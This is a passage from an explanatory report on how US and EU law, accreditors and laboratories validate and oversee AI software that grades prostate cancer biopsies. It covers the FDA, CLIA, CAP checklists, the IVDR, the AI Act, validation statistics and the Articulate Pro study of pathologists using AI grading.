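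The FDA didn't appeal. It restored the old definition on 19 September 2025 through *Medical Devices; Laboratory Developed Tests; Implementation of Vacatur* (2025). The court's decision went further than the return to enforcement discretion described in CLP's *FDA withdraws final rule regulating lab developed tests*. The FDA could change a discretionary policy on its own, but after losing in court on its authority, it would probably need a new law from Congress or a different ruling. In late November 2026, the March 2025 decision was still the latest entry on laboratory-developed tests in the College of American Pathologists' *News and Updates for Laboratories*.

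Companies and laboratories face different requirements for AI that reads slides. A company that sells a Gleason grading program to US hospitals needs FDA authorisation, which no company appears to have. A hospital laboratory that builds a similar program for its own patients can use it after establishing its performance under CLIA, even though a wrong grade would do the patient the same harm in either case.

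### What accreditors ask of AI

The College of American Pathologists can inspect laboratories on the government's behalf under CLIA, so its checklists are influential. The College announced the 2025 edition, the latest available in late November 2026, in *CAP Puts Patient Safety and Regulatory Clarity at the Forefront* (2025). That edition expanded the section on digital pathology, partly because of developments in AI, according to Newitt (2026).

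The changes the College has publicised are more about images than algorithms. In *Essential checklist updates for laboratory accreditation* (2025), Earle Collum, chair of the College's Council on Accreditation, explains that laboratories must securely link each scanned slide to the patient's identifiers and validate or verify images they send elsewhere. They must also monitor scanning failures, system availability and differences between glass and digital readings. When a pathologist regularly reads images at another site, the report must identify that site by address or code.

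These rules address the risk of mixing up patients' slides, which the FDA raised about ArteraAI Prostate. The checklist's new disclaimer about AI only prohibits laboratories from using AI tools to manipulate the College's copyrighted checklist, so it does nothing for patients.

Another addition, GEN.20315, covers identifying risks before a laboratory starts using a new method. A laboratory introducing a grading program might decide in advance what staff should do when the program fails to find tissue on a slide. But Newitt (2026) reports in *2025 checklist* that the College currently uses this item only to collect data, so a laboratory can't lose accreditation over it.

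Many older requirements apply to AI without rewording. On a College of American Pathologists podcast, Larissa Furtado, who leads work on the College's AI implementation guide, described comparing the existing checklist with AI-based molecular tests for cancer. The requirements to validate a test before use, revalidate it after a change and set cut-offs all applied. She also found that the frameworks don't fully cover the quality of training data or its separation from test data, and that they set no minimum for how well anyone must be able to explain a model's answer.

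For software that already has FDA authorisation, some professional advice is stricter than the law. CLIA calls for verification, as does *Recommendations for performance evaluation of machine learning in pathology*, a 2024 concept paper for the College by Matthew Hanna and colleagues. *Working out AI validation and implementation* (Albert, 2025) reports that laboratories should still expect to do a full validation. Nicholas Spies, a member of the College's AI committee, recommends at least as much rigour as for an ordinary laboratory test, plus attention to unusual cases, bias and clinical effects. The committee planned to submit its implementation guide to a journal in 2026.

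Most medical laboratories in Europe are accredited under ISO 15189, an international standard that covers quality management, staff competence, validation and external quality assessment. It distinguishes verification from validation much as CLIA does. A British laboratory verifies the maker's claims when it runs a program for its intended use, but has to validate the program if it changes the program or its use.

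Silberman and colleagues recommend validating the scanning process separately from the algorithm, then testing the algorithm on every scanner model that will supply it with images. They suggest comparing the software against at least three pathologists, although they accept one for a laboratory's local check. To add a scanner, a laboratory can run the software on the same slides scanned on the old and new machines and compare the results. Their example of an acceptable result is a kappa above 0.8 or agreement of at least 95%, with higher limits for riskier tasks. Gleason grading needs those higher limits because a high weighted kappa can hide confusion between Grade Groups 1 and 2.

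### A local check on 318 slides

The University of Texas Medical Branch in Galveston tested Ibex's prostate software before introducing it in early 2025. According to Albert, Harshwardhan Thaker and colleagues chose 318 archived slides, 104 with cancer and 214 benign. The slides included small cancers, unusual variants and benign tissue that resembles cancer. Thaker reviewed every slide to confirm the original diagnosis and, for the cancers, the Gleason score.

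The software rated 91% of the cancer slides as having a high probability of cancer and the rest as medium. It rated none of the cancer slides low, so Thaker calculated a sensitivity of 100%. It rated two benign slides high, so he calculated a specificity of 99%.

The two percentages use different thresholds. Sensitivity is 100% if medium and high ratings both count as warnings, but 91% if only high ratings do. The 99% specificity is for high ratings alone. Specificity with medium ratings included depends on how many benign slides were rated medium, which Albert doesn't report. With that number, pathologists would know how many extra slides to expect for review.

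The check also used diagnoses that pathologists had already made and Thaker had confirmed. It could show whether the software agreed with the department, but not how often the software would catch a cancer that everyone had missed. Ibex's own study of missed cancers is better evidence for that.

Galveston's pathologists also use the results before their own first reading, whereas the US clearance for Galen Second Read describes using them afterwards. The software sorts slides overnight. Vidarshi Muthukumarana, a urological pathologist, first looks only at those rated medium or high, so that she can order extra stains before the late-morning cut-off. She reads every slide later in the day. This seems a sensible way to save time, but Ibex's reader study doesn't show how seeing a rating in advance affects the later reading. The local check couldn't show this either, because it tested the software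 alone.

The department has been more cautious about grading. The software can assign Gleason scores, but the pathologists weren't using that function. Muthukumarana wants a study in the department to show good agreement before she relies on it.

Galveston also limits who can use the software. Residents don't get their own access because the department wants them to learn to recognise cancer unaided. Surgical pathology fellows get access after six months of training. This is practical because a pathologist who has never worked without the software may find it hard to tell when it is wrong. Pathologists there can overrule the software and remain fully responsible for the diagnosis. The College took the same position in a February 2026 statement to Congress: "AI tools make predictions. Pathologists make diagnoses" (quoted in CAP Today, 2026).

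### What 60 cases can show

The best-known number in this field comes from *Validating Whole Slide Imaging Systems for Diagnostic Purposes in Pathology* (Evans, Brown and colleagues, 2022). This guideline is for laboratories that want to read slides on a screen instead of under a microscope, which is simpler than using AI. It updated the College's 2013 advice. The College planned to review the update after four years, so a new version may be due.

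The guideline recommends at least 60 cases for each application, such as slides with the standard stain. The cases should reflect the range of specimens and diagnoses the laboratory sees. It recommends another 20 cases for an additional application, such as special stains, if the first 60 don't include it. A pathologist reads each case on glass and on screen, at least two weeks apart to reduce the effect of memory, and the laboratory compares the two diagnoses. The laboratory must resolve every disagreement and should be particularly concerned if agreement is below 95%.

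Evans and colleagues took the number from published studies, in which agreement was no better or worse in sets of more than 60 cases. Across 33 studies, the weighted average was 95.2% and the median 95.0%. About half of the studies therefore scored at or below the level at which a laboratory should start to worry, so 95% is more a measure of typical performance than a proven safety threshold. The Royal College of Pathologists' 2018 recommendations on digital pathology set no fixed number and let the size and length of a validation vary with local circumstances.

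A larger set may not change the average, but it does reduce the uncertainty. Suppose a laboratory finds agreement in 57 of 60 cases, exactly 95%. The Wilson method gives a 95% confidence interval for a proportion p from n cases, with z = 1.96:

centre = (p + z²/2n) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

margin = z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.95 and n = 60, the centre is 0.923 and the margin is 0.060, so the interval runs from about 86% to 98%. The laboratory's true disagreement rate could be anywhere from one case in 50 to one in seven. With 228 agreements in 240 cases, also 95%, the interval narrows to between 91% and 97%.

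Chance also affects which laboratories reach the 95% level. A laboratory whose true agreement is 90% has about a 14% chance of getting at least 57 out of 60. One whose true agreement is exactly 95% will fall short about a third of the time.

For AI, the study design is a bigger problem than the sample size. Under the guideline, a laboratory compares each pathologist's diagnoses on glass with the same pathologist's diagnoses on screen, to find out whether the screen changes them. A pathologist who always reads Grade Group 2 as Grade Group 3 could therefore score 100%. Evans and colleagues explicitly exclude automated image analysis, so passing shows that a laboratory's pathologists can read its scans, but not how well a program grades them.

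Suppose a laboratory used the number anyway and tested a grading program on 60 prostate cancers. If 5% of the laboratory's cancers were Grade Group 5, the set would contain about three of them. The program could get all three wrong and the other 57 right, and still reach 95%. If it got all three right, its true error rate for Grade Group 5 could still be as high as 63%. In practice the set might contain fewer than three, because a general laboratory's 60 cases would also include breast, bowel and skin specimens.

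To be reasonably sure that the error rate for a grade is below 10%, a laboratory would need to test about 29 cases of that grade with no errors. If the grade makes up 5% of cancers, finding those cases would take about 580 consecutive cancers. It makes more sense to select rare grades deliberately from the archive, as Galveston did with small and unusual cancers, and to report the result for each grade separately. The overall percentage from such a set would not represent routine work, but the laboratory would know much more about the cases where an error could do the most harm.

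### When the software changes

Local validation applies to a particular software version on particular equipment. Ibex recently added benign lookalikes to the findings its breast program highlights, and at Galveston's request it was working on prostate chips, the loose fragments that surgeons remove to relieve a blocked bladder. Such changes are useful, but Furtado says current frameworks do not specify when an update is just a patch and when it requires full revalidation.

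A laboratory can at least keep its original validation slides and run them through each new version. It should compare the results slide by slide, because individual grades can change while average accuracy stays the same, as happened in Boman and colleagues' comparison of two ways of finding tissue. If the changed slides cluster around the boundary between Grade Groups 2 and 3, the laboratory needs a larger test before it switches to the new version.

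A laboratory needs a record of which version of the AI analysed each patient's slides, on which scanner and with what settings. If the manufacturer later finds a fault in one version, a laboratory without that record can't tell whose biopsies to re-read. Testing on a fixed set of slides won't reveal drift caused by changes in patients or staining, so the laboratory has to keep monitoring the AI between updates.

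This work takes staff time, and many hospitals haven't decided how to do it. In August 2026, Silberman told The Pathologist that many healthcare organisations were deploying digital pathology and AI without consistent guidance on validation, quality assurance or monitoring.

### Gottlieb's proposal for academic medical centres

In a 2026 article in JAMA Health Forum, Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner now at the American Enterprise Institute, proposed that Congress create a separate regulatory framework for AI models that academic medical centres build and use themselves. He thinks these models should neither face the rules for commercial devices nor go unregulated. *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*, published by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, summarises his article and reports that three experts who spoke to RAPS supported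 the plan.

There is a reasonable case for a centre using its own model. The model only has to work on that centre's patients, scanners and stains, whereas a commercial program has to work in hospitals its maker has never seen. The centre can also compare the model's answers with its patients' later outcomes. Some academic hospitals also want more freedom. UC Health's *Better care at lower cost through patient-centered artificial intelligence regulatory sandboxes* (2026), a letter from the University of California's health system to the federal government, asks for sandboxes, which are supervised settings where hospitals can try new technology under adapted rules.

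Others want the FDA to do more. Stanford Law School's *JAMA Report Co-Authored by Stanford Professor Michelle Mello Calls for Stronger Oversight* describes an October 2025 report, published before Gottlieb's proposal, that recommends expanding the FDA's role and developing better ways to measure whether AI works in clinical practice.

One objection is that the people who build a model would also judge whether it is good enough. Even a prestigious hospital can have too few Grade Group 5 cancers to test a model properly. Models also tend to be used beyond the centre that built them. If a centre shares its model with an affiliated hospital that uses a different scanner, the argument from local knowledge no longer holds, so Congress would have to decide when an in-house model becomes a product.

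The effect would also differ between pathology and radiology. A program that reads slides inside a hospital's own laboratory already falls under CLIA, and the FDA has had little authority over it since the Texas ruling, so a new framework could add oversight. CLIA doesn't cover a program that reads the same patient's MRI scan, because a scan is not a laboratory specimen. Gottlieb's framework could subject that program to lighter rules than the FDA's.

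## A Gleason grading program under European Union law

The FDA appears not to have authorised any Gleason grading program, but hospitals in the European Union can buy one. Galen Prostate, Ibex's European product, gives pathologists a Gleason score and tumour size for each cancer slide, according to a company announcement on PR Newswire. Unlike Galen Second Read, the company's US product, it analyses a biopsy before the pathologist looks at it.

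Tempus' *The landmark journey of Paige Prostate* describes an "extended intended use" for the software outside the United States. It also describes a study in which the software improved the correlation between Gleason scores from the biopsy and from the removed prostate.

Both companies report approval under the In Vitro Diagnostic Regulation (IVDR), the EU law on tests that examine specimens from the body. A second law, the AI Act, will add duties such as record-keeping and human oversight. For cancer grading software, these duties start on 2 August 2028, but a proposal now before the European Parliament could remove most of them before then.

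### Class C and the notified body

The IVDR, formally *Regulation (EU) 2017/746 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), sorts tests into four classes, from A (lowest risk) to D (highest). Class C includes devices intended "to be used in screening, diagnosis, or staging of cancer".

That list does not include grading, which differs from staging. A grading program still belongs in class C because the grade is part of the diagnosis a pathologist reports. The same rule also covers devices for managing patients with a life-threatening disease, so a manufacturer would gain little by arguing that grading is not diagnosis. NICE's *Regulatory information* on Paige Prostate also lists the product as class C under the IVDR.

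A program that only marks suspicious glands is also in class C. The classification therefore doesn't reflect the extra harm a wrong grade can do, so the evidence requirements have to account for it.

Until May 2022, new products came under a 1998 directive that let manufacturers certify most tests themselves. NICE notes that Paige Prostate was registered with the Dutch authority on this basis. Under the IVDR, a class C product needs a certificate from a notified body. BSI, a notified body, says in *IVDR Conformity Assessment Routes* (2026) that the assessment usually requires an audit of the manufacturer's quality management system.

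The notified body also examines technical documentation, but for class C it is only required to examine that of at least one representative device in each group of similar devices. If a company sells only a grading program, the notified body examines that program's documentation. A company with several similar programs could put one on the market before anyone outside the company has read its documentation. After certification, the notified body audits the company at least once a year, and a certificate lasts at most five years.

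A laboratory can check whether a class C product is certified under the IVDR by looking for a four-digit number next to the CE mark. This number identifies the notified body. A product that its manufacturer certified under the old directive doesn't have one.

The wording of company announcements is less reliable. Aiforia, a Finnish company, announced a "CE-IVD marked" program that reports Grade Groups. 1stOncology's *Indica Labs achieves CE-IVD certification for AI-based Prostate Cancer Detection* uses a similar label for HALO Prostate AI, another grading program. "CE-IVD" usually referred to a mark under the old directive, and "certification" under that directive often meant the company's own declaration. Either company could have obtained an IVDR certificate since, so a buyer should ask to see one.

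The wait for a certificate has been hard to predict. New EU rules on notified bodies' quotations and timelines should help, but according to Morgan Lewis' *Recent EU and UK Medical Devices Developments* (2026), they will not apply to contracts signed before 25 February 2027. Notified bodies have questioned whether they have the resources to comply.

### Three kinds of evidence

The manufacturer makes the case for its product in a performance evaluation, which covers scientific validity, analytical performance and clinical performance. TÜV NORD's *IVDR 2017/746* reproduces the rules. They are complicated enough that MedTech Europe's *Clinical Evidence Requirements under the EU In Vitro Diagnostics Regulation (IVDR)* (2023), a set of questions and answers from the industry's trade association, runs to 129 pages.

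Scientific validity is the link between what a test measures and a medical condition. To show this link for Grade Groups, the manufacturer can rely on published research, such as the study of recurrence in 20,845 surgical patients. A company that invented its own "aggressiveness score" would have to prove the link itself.

Analytical performance is a test's ability to detect or measure its target correctly. Most of the IVDR's examples come from laboratory chemistry, such as the smallest amount of a substance that a test can detect. A grading program doesn't measure a substance, so the manufacturer has to adapt these criteria to slide images. Precision here means whether a slide gets the same grade when a laboratory rescans it or uses another scanner, and interference means the effect of folds, pen marks and faded stains.

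Clinical performance is how well a product's results correspond to patients' actual conditions when its intended users use it on the intended patients. Measuring this for a grading program usually means comparing its grades with those of an expert panel. The manufacturer must run a clinical performance study unless it can justify relying on other data, such as published results.

Unlike the US regulation for Paige Prostate and Galen Second Read, the IVDR doesn't expressly require a reader study. A notified body could still ask for one, because clinical performance depends partly on the intended user. If Galen Prostate's grade is on the screen before the pathologist starts reading, it could affect the final diagnosis, and a test of the software alone wouldn't measure that effect.

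Software manufacturers must also identify the databases and other sources behind their product's decisions. For a grading program, an auditor can ask which hospitals supplied the training slides, who graded them and whether any of the same patients appear in the test set.

Most of the file is confidential, but manufacturers of class C devices must write a public summary of safety and performance for users, which the notified body checks. The manufacturer must also update the performance evaluation report at least once a year, so a laboratory can reasonably ask what changed in the last update. If the file never changes while dozens of hospitals use the product, that suggests nobody is collecting results from them.

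### "State of the art" instead of a pass mark

The IVDR sets no minimum kappa for a grading program. The manufacturer must describe the state of the art, meaning what current good practice achieves, and use it to decide which results would make the product's benefits outweigh its risks. The notified body then judges whether that reasoning is sound.

HALO Prostate AI's maker compared the program's Gleason scores with those of pathologists from ten hospitals, including nine certified specialists in urological pathology. The average quadratic weighted kappa was 0.8 in one group of patients and 0.7 in another, which the company called high concordance.

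| Benchmark from earlier studies | Kappa between pathologists | HALO at 0.8 | HALO at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range given by Mulliqi and colleagues | 0.30–0.70 | Above | At the top |
| Typical for expert urological pathologists | About 0.79 | About equal | Below |
| Specialists on random ProMort cores | 0.90–0.94 | Below | Below |

None of these comparisons is quite fair, because the slides were different. A sound performance evaluation would use the same slides, set the acceptable difference in performance in advance and justify the choice of pathologists. General pathologists are the right comparison for a hospital without specialists, but a program that only matches them could make grading worse at a specialist centre.

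EU law sets fixed requirements for some tests through "common specifications", which the Commission can adopt. Those for HIV tests set minimum numbers of samples and levels of performance. A laboratory can establish fairly reliably whether a blood sample contains HIV, but experts often disagree about whether a slide shows Grade Group 2 or 3. The Commission doesn't appear to have adopted common specifications for grading software.

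An advantage of the flexible benchmark is that it can rise. If newer programs make fewer errors between Grade Groups 2 and 3, an older program's manufacturer should take that into account in the annual update. The disadvantage, similar to that of the FDA's "acceptable" performance, is that two notified bodies could accept different benchmarks, and a hospital may have no way to tell which product had to meet the higher one.

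### Older products and programs made in hospitals

Manufacturers of older class C products have until 31 December 2028 to move to the IVDR, provided they don't significantly change the product's design or purpose in the meantime. They must also have declared before 26 May 2022 that the product met the old directive, applied to a notified body by 26 May 2026 and signed an agreement with one by 26 September 2026.

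Under that last condition, retraining a grading program to fix a known weakness would probably count as a significant change, so the manufacturer would need an IVDR certificate before selling the improved version. Until then, it can keep selling the weaker one. A laboratory with an older product therefore has reason to ask which known errors the manufacturer hasn't been able to correct.

Hospitals can also make and use their own tests under an exemption for health institutions. A hospital that builds a grading program still has to meet the IVDR's general safety and performance requirements, but it doesn't need a notified body to assess the program. Its laboratory must comply with ISO 15189 or equivalent national rules, and the hospital must publish a declaration about the program and review experience from its use.

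The exemption ends if the hospital transfers the program to another legal entity or makes it on an industrial scale. It is therefore fairly clear that a university hospital that shares its program with a separately owned hospital nearby has to follow the rules for manufacturers. Gottlieb's US proposal for academic medical centres leaves open how such sharing would be treated.

From 31 December 2030, the hospital must also justify why no equivalent product on the market meets its patients' needs at the appropriate level of performance. Certified grading programs are already on sale, so the lower cost of the hospital's own program won't be enough. A better justification might be that commercial programs perform badly on the hospital's stains, supported by a comparison on its own slides.

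### What the AI Act adds

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies its strictest product rules to "high-risk" systems. These include AI that is itself a diagnostic device requiring review by a notified body, so a commercial grading program in class C qualifies. The Act also covers manufacturers outside the EU that sell there, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows, so it applies to Ibex in Israel and Tempus in the United States. A product can fall under both the AI Act and EU device law, according to joint guidance from the EU's device and AI advisory groups, MDCG (2025).

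A hospital's own program doesn't go through a notified body, so it appears to fall outside the high-risk category. If so, the programs with the least outside review will also be subject to the fewest AI-specific requirements.

The table sets out the main duties and gives examples of what someone could check.

| Duty | What the AI Act requires | What a pathologist or auditor could check |
|---|---|---|
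| Data governance | Relevant, sufficiently representative data and an examination for bias | Numbers of training and test slides by hospital, scanner and Grade Group |
| Automatic logs | The system can record events throughout its lifetime | Whether staff can reconstruct how the program graded a particular slide |
| Instructions for use | Capabilities, limits, foreseeable risks and input requirements | Whether the laboratory's scanner and specimens match the instructions |
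| Human oversight | People can understand, disregard and override the output, and stay aware of automation bias | How a pathologist changes the program's grade, and whether they can do so before it enters the report |
| Accuracy | An appropriate level of accuracy, with metrics declared in the instructions | Separate results for cancers and for each Grade Group |
| Hospital duties | Trained overseers, monitoring, suitable input data and retained logs | Names, training records and the procedure for stopping the program |

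Whether a test set is "representative" depends on the program's intended purpose. A test set with as few Grade Group 1 slides as the Iraqi study's couldn't support a claim about that grade, and an auditor who sees only the total number of slides would miss this.

The Act states what logs are for, such as identifying risks and monitoring the system in use, but it doesn't list the fields that diagnostic software must record. One way to test the logs is to choose a signed report from the previous month and ask the laboratory for the slide, scanner, software version and proposed grade behind it.

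Logs are much more useful if they also contain the pathologist's final grade, which the Act doesn't clearly require. Suppose a local validation finds that the program grades 15% of cancers wrongly. The laboratory should then expect about 150 wrong grades in the next 1,000 cancers. If the logs show that pathologists changed only 40 grades, at least 110 errors probably reached the final reports, even if every change was correct.

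Manufacturers and hospitals must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other laws require longer. Six months is a short period for prostate cancer, because a man on active surveillance may not have another biopsy for two or three years. If that biopsy reveals that the program misread the first one, the hospital may already have deleted the log. Storing the software version and proposed grade with the patient's record would avoid this problem at little cost.

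The Act requires the manufacturer to enable the people overseeing the software to remain aware of automation bias, their tendency to rely on it too much. A warning in the manual might formally meet this requirement, but it would be a weak safeguard for a pathologist reading dozens of slides a day. A manufacturer could instead hide the program's grade until the pathologist has entered one. The Act doesn't prescribe this, and Galen Prostate suits a different way of working, because its early analysis lets laboratories sort and prepare cases in advance.

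A laboratory can test oversight directly by mixing a few archived slides that the program is known to misgrade into the pathologists' cases. If pathologists correct 30 of 40 such grades, they have accepted a quarter of the errors. Articulate Pro, a study in which pathologists in three English hospital trusts graded with AI, is also relevant to oversight.

The accuracy duty leaves room for selective reporting. A manufacturer could declare only the kappa for all slides, which is higher because it includes benign slides, and leave out the kappa for cancers alone.

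Hospitals also have duties under the Act. They must follow the manufacturer's instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority, and stop using the system if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk. They must also tell people when certain high-risk AI is used in decisions about them, but this duty covers a separate list of uses, not AI that is high-risk because it is a medical device. The provision therefore does not entitle a patient to know that a program proposed his grade, although national law may.

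### The law in December 2026

A grading program on sale now has to comply with the IVDR or its transitional rules, but not yet with the AI Act's high-risk duties. Those duties were due to start for medical devices on 2 August 2027, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them by a year. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* (2026).

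| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 26 May 2022 | The IVDR starts to apply |
| 26 September 2026 | Deadline for makers of older class C products to have an agreement with a notified body |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act's high-risk duties start for medical devices |
| 31 December 2028 | Transition ends for older class C products |
| 31 December 2030 | Hospitals must justify using their own test instead of an equivalent product |

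The postponement could last longer than a year for some products. The AI Act generally exempts systems already on the market when the high-risk duties start, unless their design later changes significantly. A manufacturer that launches a grading program in early 2028 and makes no significant design changes might never have to add the logs or oversight features. Hospitals that want these features can require them in the purchase contract.

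Parliament wanted the Omnibus to move the AI requirements for medical technology into the device laws, but the Council, which represents national governments, succeeded in keeping parallel requirements, according to MedTech Europe. Machinery manufacturers did get such a change, Morgan Lewis notes. For medical devices, the compromise gives the Commission power to limit duplicate requirements, as Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026) explains.

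The debate is now about a separate reform of the device laws. The Commission proposed it on 16 December 2025, after an evaluation found that the current rules had caused unnecessary costs and administrative bottlenecks (Amand-Eeckhout, 2026, *Medical devices*). Among other changes, the reform would end the five-year limit on certificates.

The important change for AI is to an annex of the AI Act that lists product laws in two sections. The Act's high-risk requirements apply directly only to products under Section A, and the proposal would move the IVDR to Section B, according to Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation*. A grading program would then have to meet these requirements only if the Commission adopted further legislation applying them to medical devices.

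Parliament's health committee voted on the reform on 3 December 2026. Its version largely keeps the Commission's proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The vote did not change the law. Parliament and the Council decide on an equal footing (European Parliament, 2025), and the Council has already defended parallel requirements this year.

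Manufacturers meanwhile have to decide whether to prepare for rules that may disappear. Logging is probably worth building anyway, because it helps a company investigate complaints and gather the evidence that the IVDR requires after a product goes on sale. The expense of a second set of compliance documents is harder to justify before the outcome is known.

### Do the two laws duplicate each other?

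MedTech Europe's *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* uses pathology software as an example in its case for the change. It argues that a company selling AI for cancer detection already has to demonstrate clinical validity, monitor the product after sale and manage its safety throughout its life, and that a separate conformity process for the AI would repeat that work "without adding a single meaningful patient safety check". The article cites the regulation for other medical devices. Software that reads tissue slides normally comes under the IVDR instead, but the argument is the same for both.

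The IVDR and the AI Act both require risk management, a quality system, technical documentation, cybersecurity and monitoring after release. The IVDR also requires performance figures in the instructions for use, so the AI Act's duty to declare accuracy adds little for a grading program. Checking the same facts twice leaves notified bodies less time for other products.

The claim about a separate process is weaker, because under the AI Act the notified body is meant to check the AI requirements as part of the IVDR assessment, and the manufacturer can keep one set of technical documents. The extra burden is still considerable, since those documents have to cover more and the notified body needs staff who understand AI. Duplicated paperwork could be removed without removing the duties.

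Health Action International, which campaigns on access to medicines and health technology, argues in *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) that medical AI should stay under the AI Act. It warns of fragmentation, legal uncertainty and inconsistent standards across sectors. For example, the Act separately lists emergency patient triage as a high-risk use, so a hospital could have duties under the Act for its triage software but not for the program that grades its biopsies. The group also argues that uncertainty could slow adoption, because people need to trust medical AI before they will use it.

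TÜV-Verband, the German association of testing organisations, warned in response to the committee's vote that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. Some TÜV companies are notified bodies and would lose business from fewer checks, while MedTech Europe's members would save money.

The case for the AI Act is strongest on logs, automation bias and the duties of hospitals. A manufacturer could address the first two under the IVDR's general rules on risk and usability, but those rules do not specify what a grading program should record or mention a pathologist's tendency to accept its answer. The IVDR requires the manufacturer to identify the sources of its training data, while the AI Act also directly addresses whether the data represent the patients.

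MedTech Europe says that moving to Section B wouldn't reduce oversight, because the device laws would apply the necessary checks. That depends on what the Commission adopts afterwards. Further legislation could restore the requirements for logs and oversight features, but it might not restore the duties on hospitals, because for products already in Section B the AI Act refers only to the requirements for the system itself. Laboratories accredited under ISO 15189 would still have to show that their staff are competent, but accreditation is voluntary in much of Europe.

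## Articulate Pro: pathologists grading with AI in three English hospital trusts

Under the AI Act's oversight duty, patients will depend on pathologists to notice when a grading program is wrong. Articulate Pro shows how pathologists worked with such a program in routine care. Over about two years from June 2022, specialists at hospital trusts in Oxford, Coventry and Bristol used the Paige Prostate Suite, which detects and grades cancer, to report 1,049 prostate biopsies. They also reported 564 without it, as a baseline. Paige can sell the grading module in the UK, although the US authorisation excludes grading.

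*An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting* (Browning, Colling and colleagues, 2026) gives results for two ways of working. In a second read, pathologists form an opinion before they see the AI's output, which takes longer but keeps that opinion independent. In a concurrent read, they can look at the output from the start, which can save time but leaves them more exposed to automation bias.

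### Four phases, one after another

The hospitals moved through four phases in order, so how a pathologist read a biopsy depended on its date rather than on random allocation. The hospitals included consecutive cases as far as their workload allowed. Browning and colleagues do not say which hospital is which.

| Phase | How pathologists worked | Site A | Site B | Site C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Without AI | 303 | 136 | 125 |
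| 2 | Second read, pilot | 25 | 13 | 10 |
| 3 | Second read | 250 | 136 | 11 |
| 4 | Concurrent read | 336 | 157 | 111 |

All 11 pathologists were urological specialists, and each practised on about 20 example cases first. The hospitals did not adjust the software to their own slides. They excluded 47 of 1,660 cases, 14 of them because of problems with the AI platform.

In phase 3, the pathologist had to complete the diagnosis, including any extra stains or second opinions, and lock it in a study database before opening the AI's result. They then had to investigate any disagreement with the AI about the highest Grade Group, or about whether the case contained cancer or ASAP (suspicious glands that fall short of a firm diagnosis). They could order more stains or ask a colleague. A disagreement between Grade Groups 4 and 5 didn't require investigation, because it rarely affects treatment.

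The colleague could see both earlier opinions. Browning et al. chose this because it resembles normal practice, but the colleague may have leaned towards one of the two grades as a result.

Site C stopped phase 3 after 11 cases because the data entry and compulsory reviews took too long, so the second-read results come from sites A and B only. In phase 4, pathologists could open the AI's output at any time and didn't have to record an opinion first.

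The study's ISRCTN entry, *Examining the impacts of pathologists using the assistance of computer technology* (2022), classifies it as an evaluation of clinical care, not research. The entry dates from August 2022, four months after the first enrolment it lists, so it is weak evidence that the investigators chose which outcomes to measure before seeing any data.

### What the second read changed

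The second read changed 21 of 386 reports (5.4%). The Grade Group rose in 12 and fell in seven. The other two diagnoses changed from benign, one to Grade Group 1 cancer and the other to ASAP.

Panels of pathologists, urologists and oncologists judged that five of the changes, or 1.3% of all the patients, might have affected management. With so few cases, the true share could be between about 0.6% and 3%.

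| First opinion | AI's result | Final report | Possible effect on management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade Group 3 | Grade Group 2 | Grade Group 2 | Active surveillance became an option, but the man had radiotherapy and hormones |
| Grade Group 2 | Grade Group 4 | Grade Group 3 | Surveillance was no longer an option, and the man had his prostate removed |
| Grade Group 3 | Grade Group 4 | Grade Group 4 | Treatment became more likely than watchful waiting |
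| Benign | Grade Group 1 | Grade Group 1 | The man went on active surveillance |
| Benign | No grade listed | ASAP | Doctors would repeat the biopsy sooner if his PSA rose |

Nine of the 19 grade changes crossed the boundary between Grade Groups 2 and 3, but the panels thought only two of the nine might have mattered. Other findings had probably determined the treatment for some of these men, including one whose bone scan was positive.

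The final grade matched the AI's in nine of the 19 cases. In four, it fell between the pathologist's first grade and the AI's. In two others, the AI suggested raising Grade Group 3 to 4, but the pathologist lowered it to 2 after review. So the software often helped by prompting the pathologist to review a case, even when its own grade differed from the final one.

A colleague's second look might have changed some of these reports without any software, since specialists often disagreed with the first Gleason score in the study by Nguyen and colleagues. The protocol triggered 142 reviews, about seven for each changed report and 28 for each change that might have affected management. Articulate Pro needed a comparison group in which colleagues reviewed 142 randomly chosen cases. Without one, we can't tell whether the AI selected cases for review any better than chance.

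The protocol did not trigger a review when the pathologist and the AI made the same mistake. It also did not trigger one in 18 cases where they disagreed over whether the cancer was Grade Group 4 or 5.

The pathologists didn't simply adopt the AI's grades. They and the AI gave different Grade Groups in 114 of 281 cancers, but the pathologists changed only 19 grades. Cohen's kappa between them and the AI was 0.51 at site A and 0.38 at site B. These figures appear to be unweighted, so they look worse than the weighted ones from earlier studies. In a baseline exercise, the study's pathologists had a kappa of 0.63 with one another. No independent panel graded the cases, so the pathologists may have been right to reject most of the AI's grades, or they may have been reluctant to change grades they had just locked.

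Even the locked opinion was not fully independent. The pathologist whose "benign" case became Grade Group 1 had already seen the tiny focus of cancer, thought it was probably benign, was considering an extra stain, and expected the AI to flag it. According to Browning and colleagues, the pathologist would have ordered the stain without the AI. On that account, the AI didn't find a cancer the pathologist would otherwise have missed, although the case is one of the five that might have affected management.

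Knowing about the later check may also make pathologists more cautious. At site A, ASAP rose from 5.9% of diagnoses at baseline to 9.2% in phase 3. Browning and colleagues suggest this may be chance, or that pathologists were overthinking cases to avoid mistakes that the AI check would reveal.

### What the concurrent read saved

Browning and colleagues assessed the concurrent read by comparing phase 4 with phase 1. Turnaround is the time from the biopsy's arrival in the laboratory to the signed report, including nights and waiting. The extra stains are immunohistochemistry, which pathologists use mainly when a diagnosis is uncertain.

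| | Site A | Site B | Site C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean turnaround without AI | 163 hours | 134 hours | 303 hours |
| Mean turnaround with AI | 131 hours | 140 hours | 274 hours |
| Adjusted change in hours (95% interval) | −30.1 (−40.7 to −19.5) | +6.4 (−7.8 to +20.6) | −28.9 (−61.1 to +3.4) |
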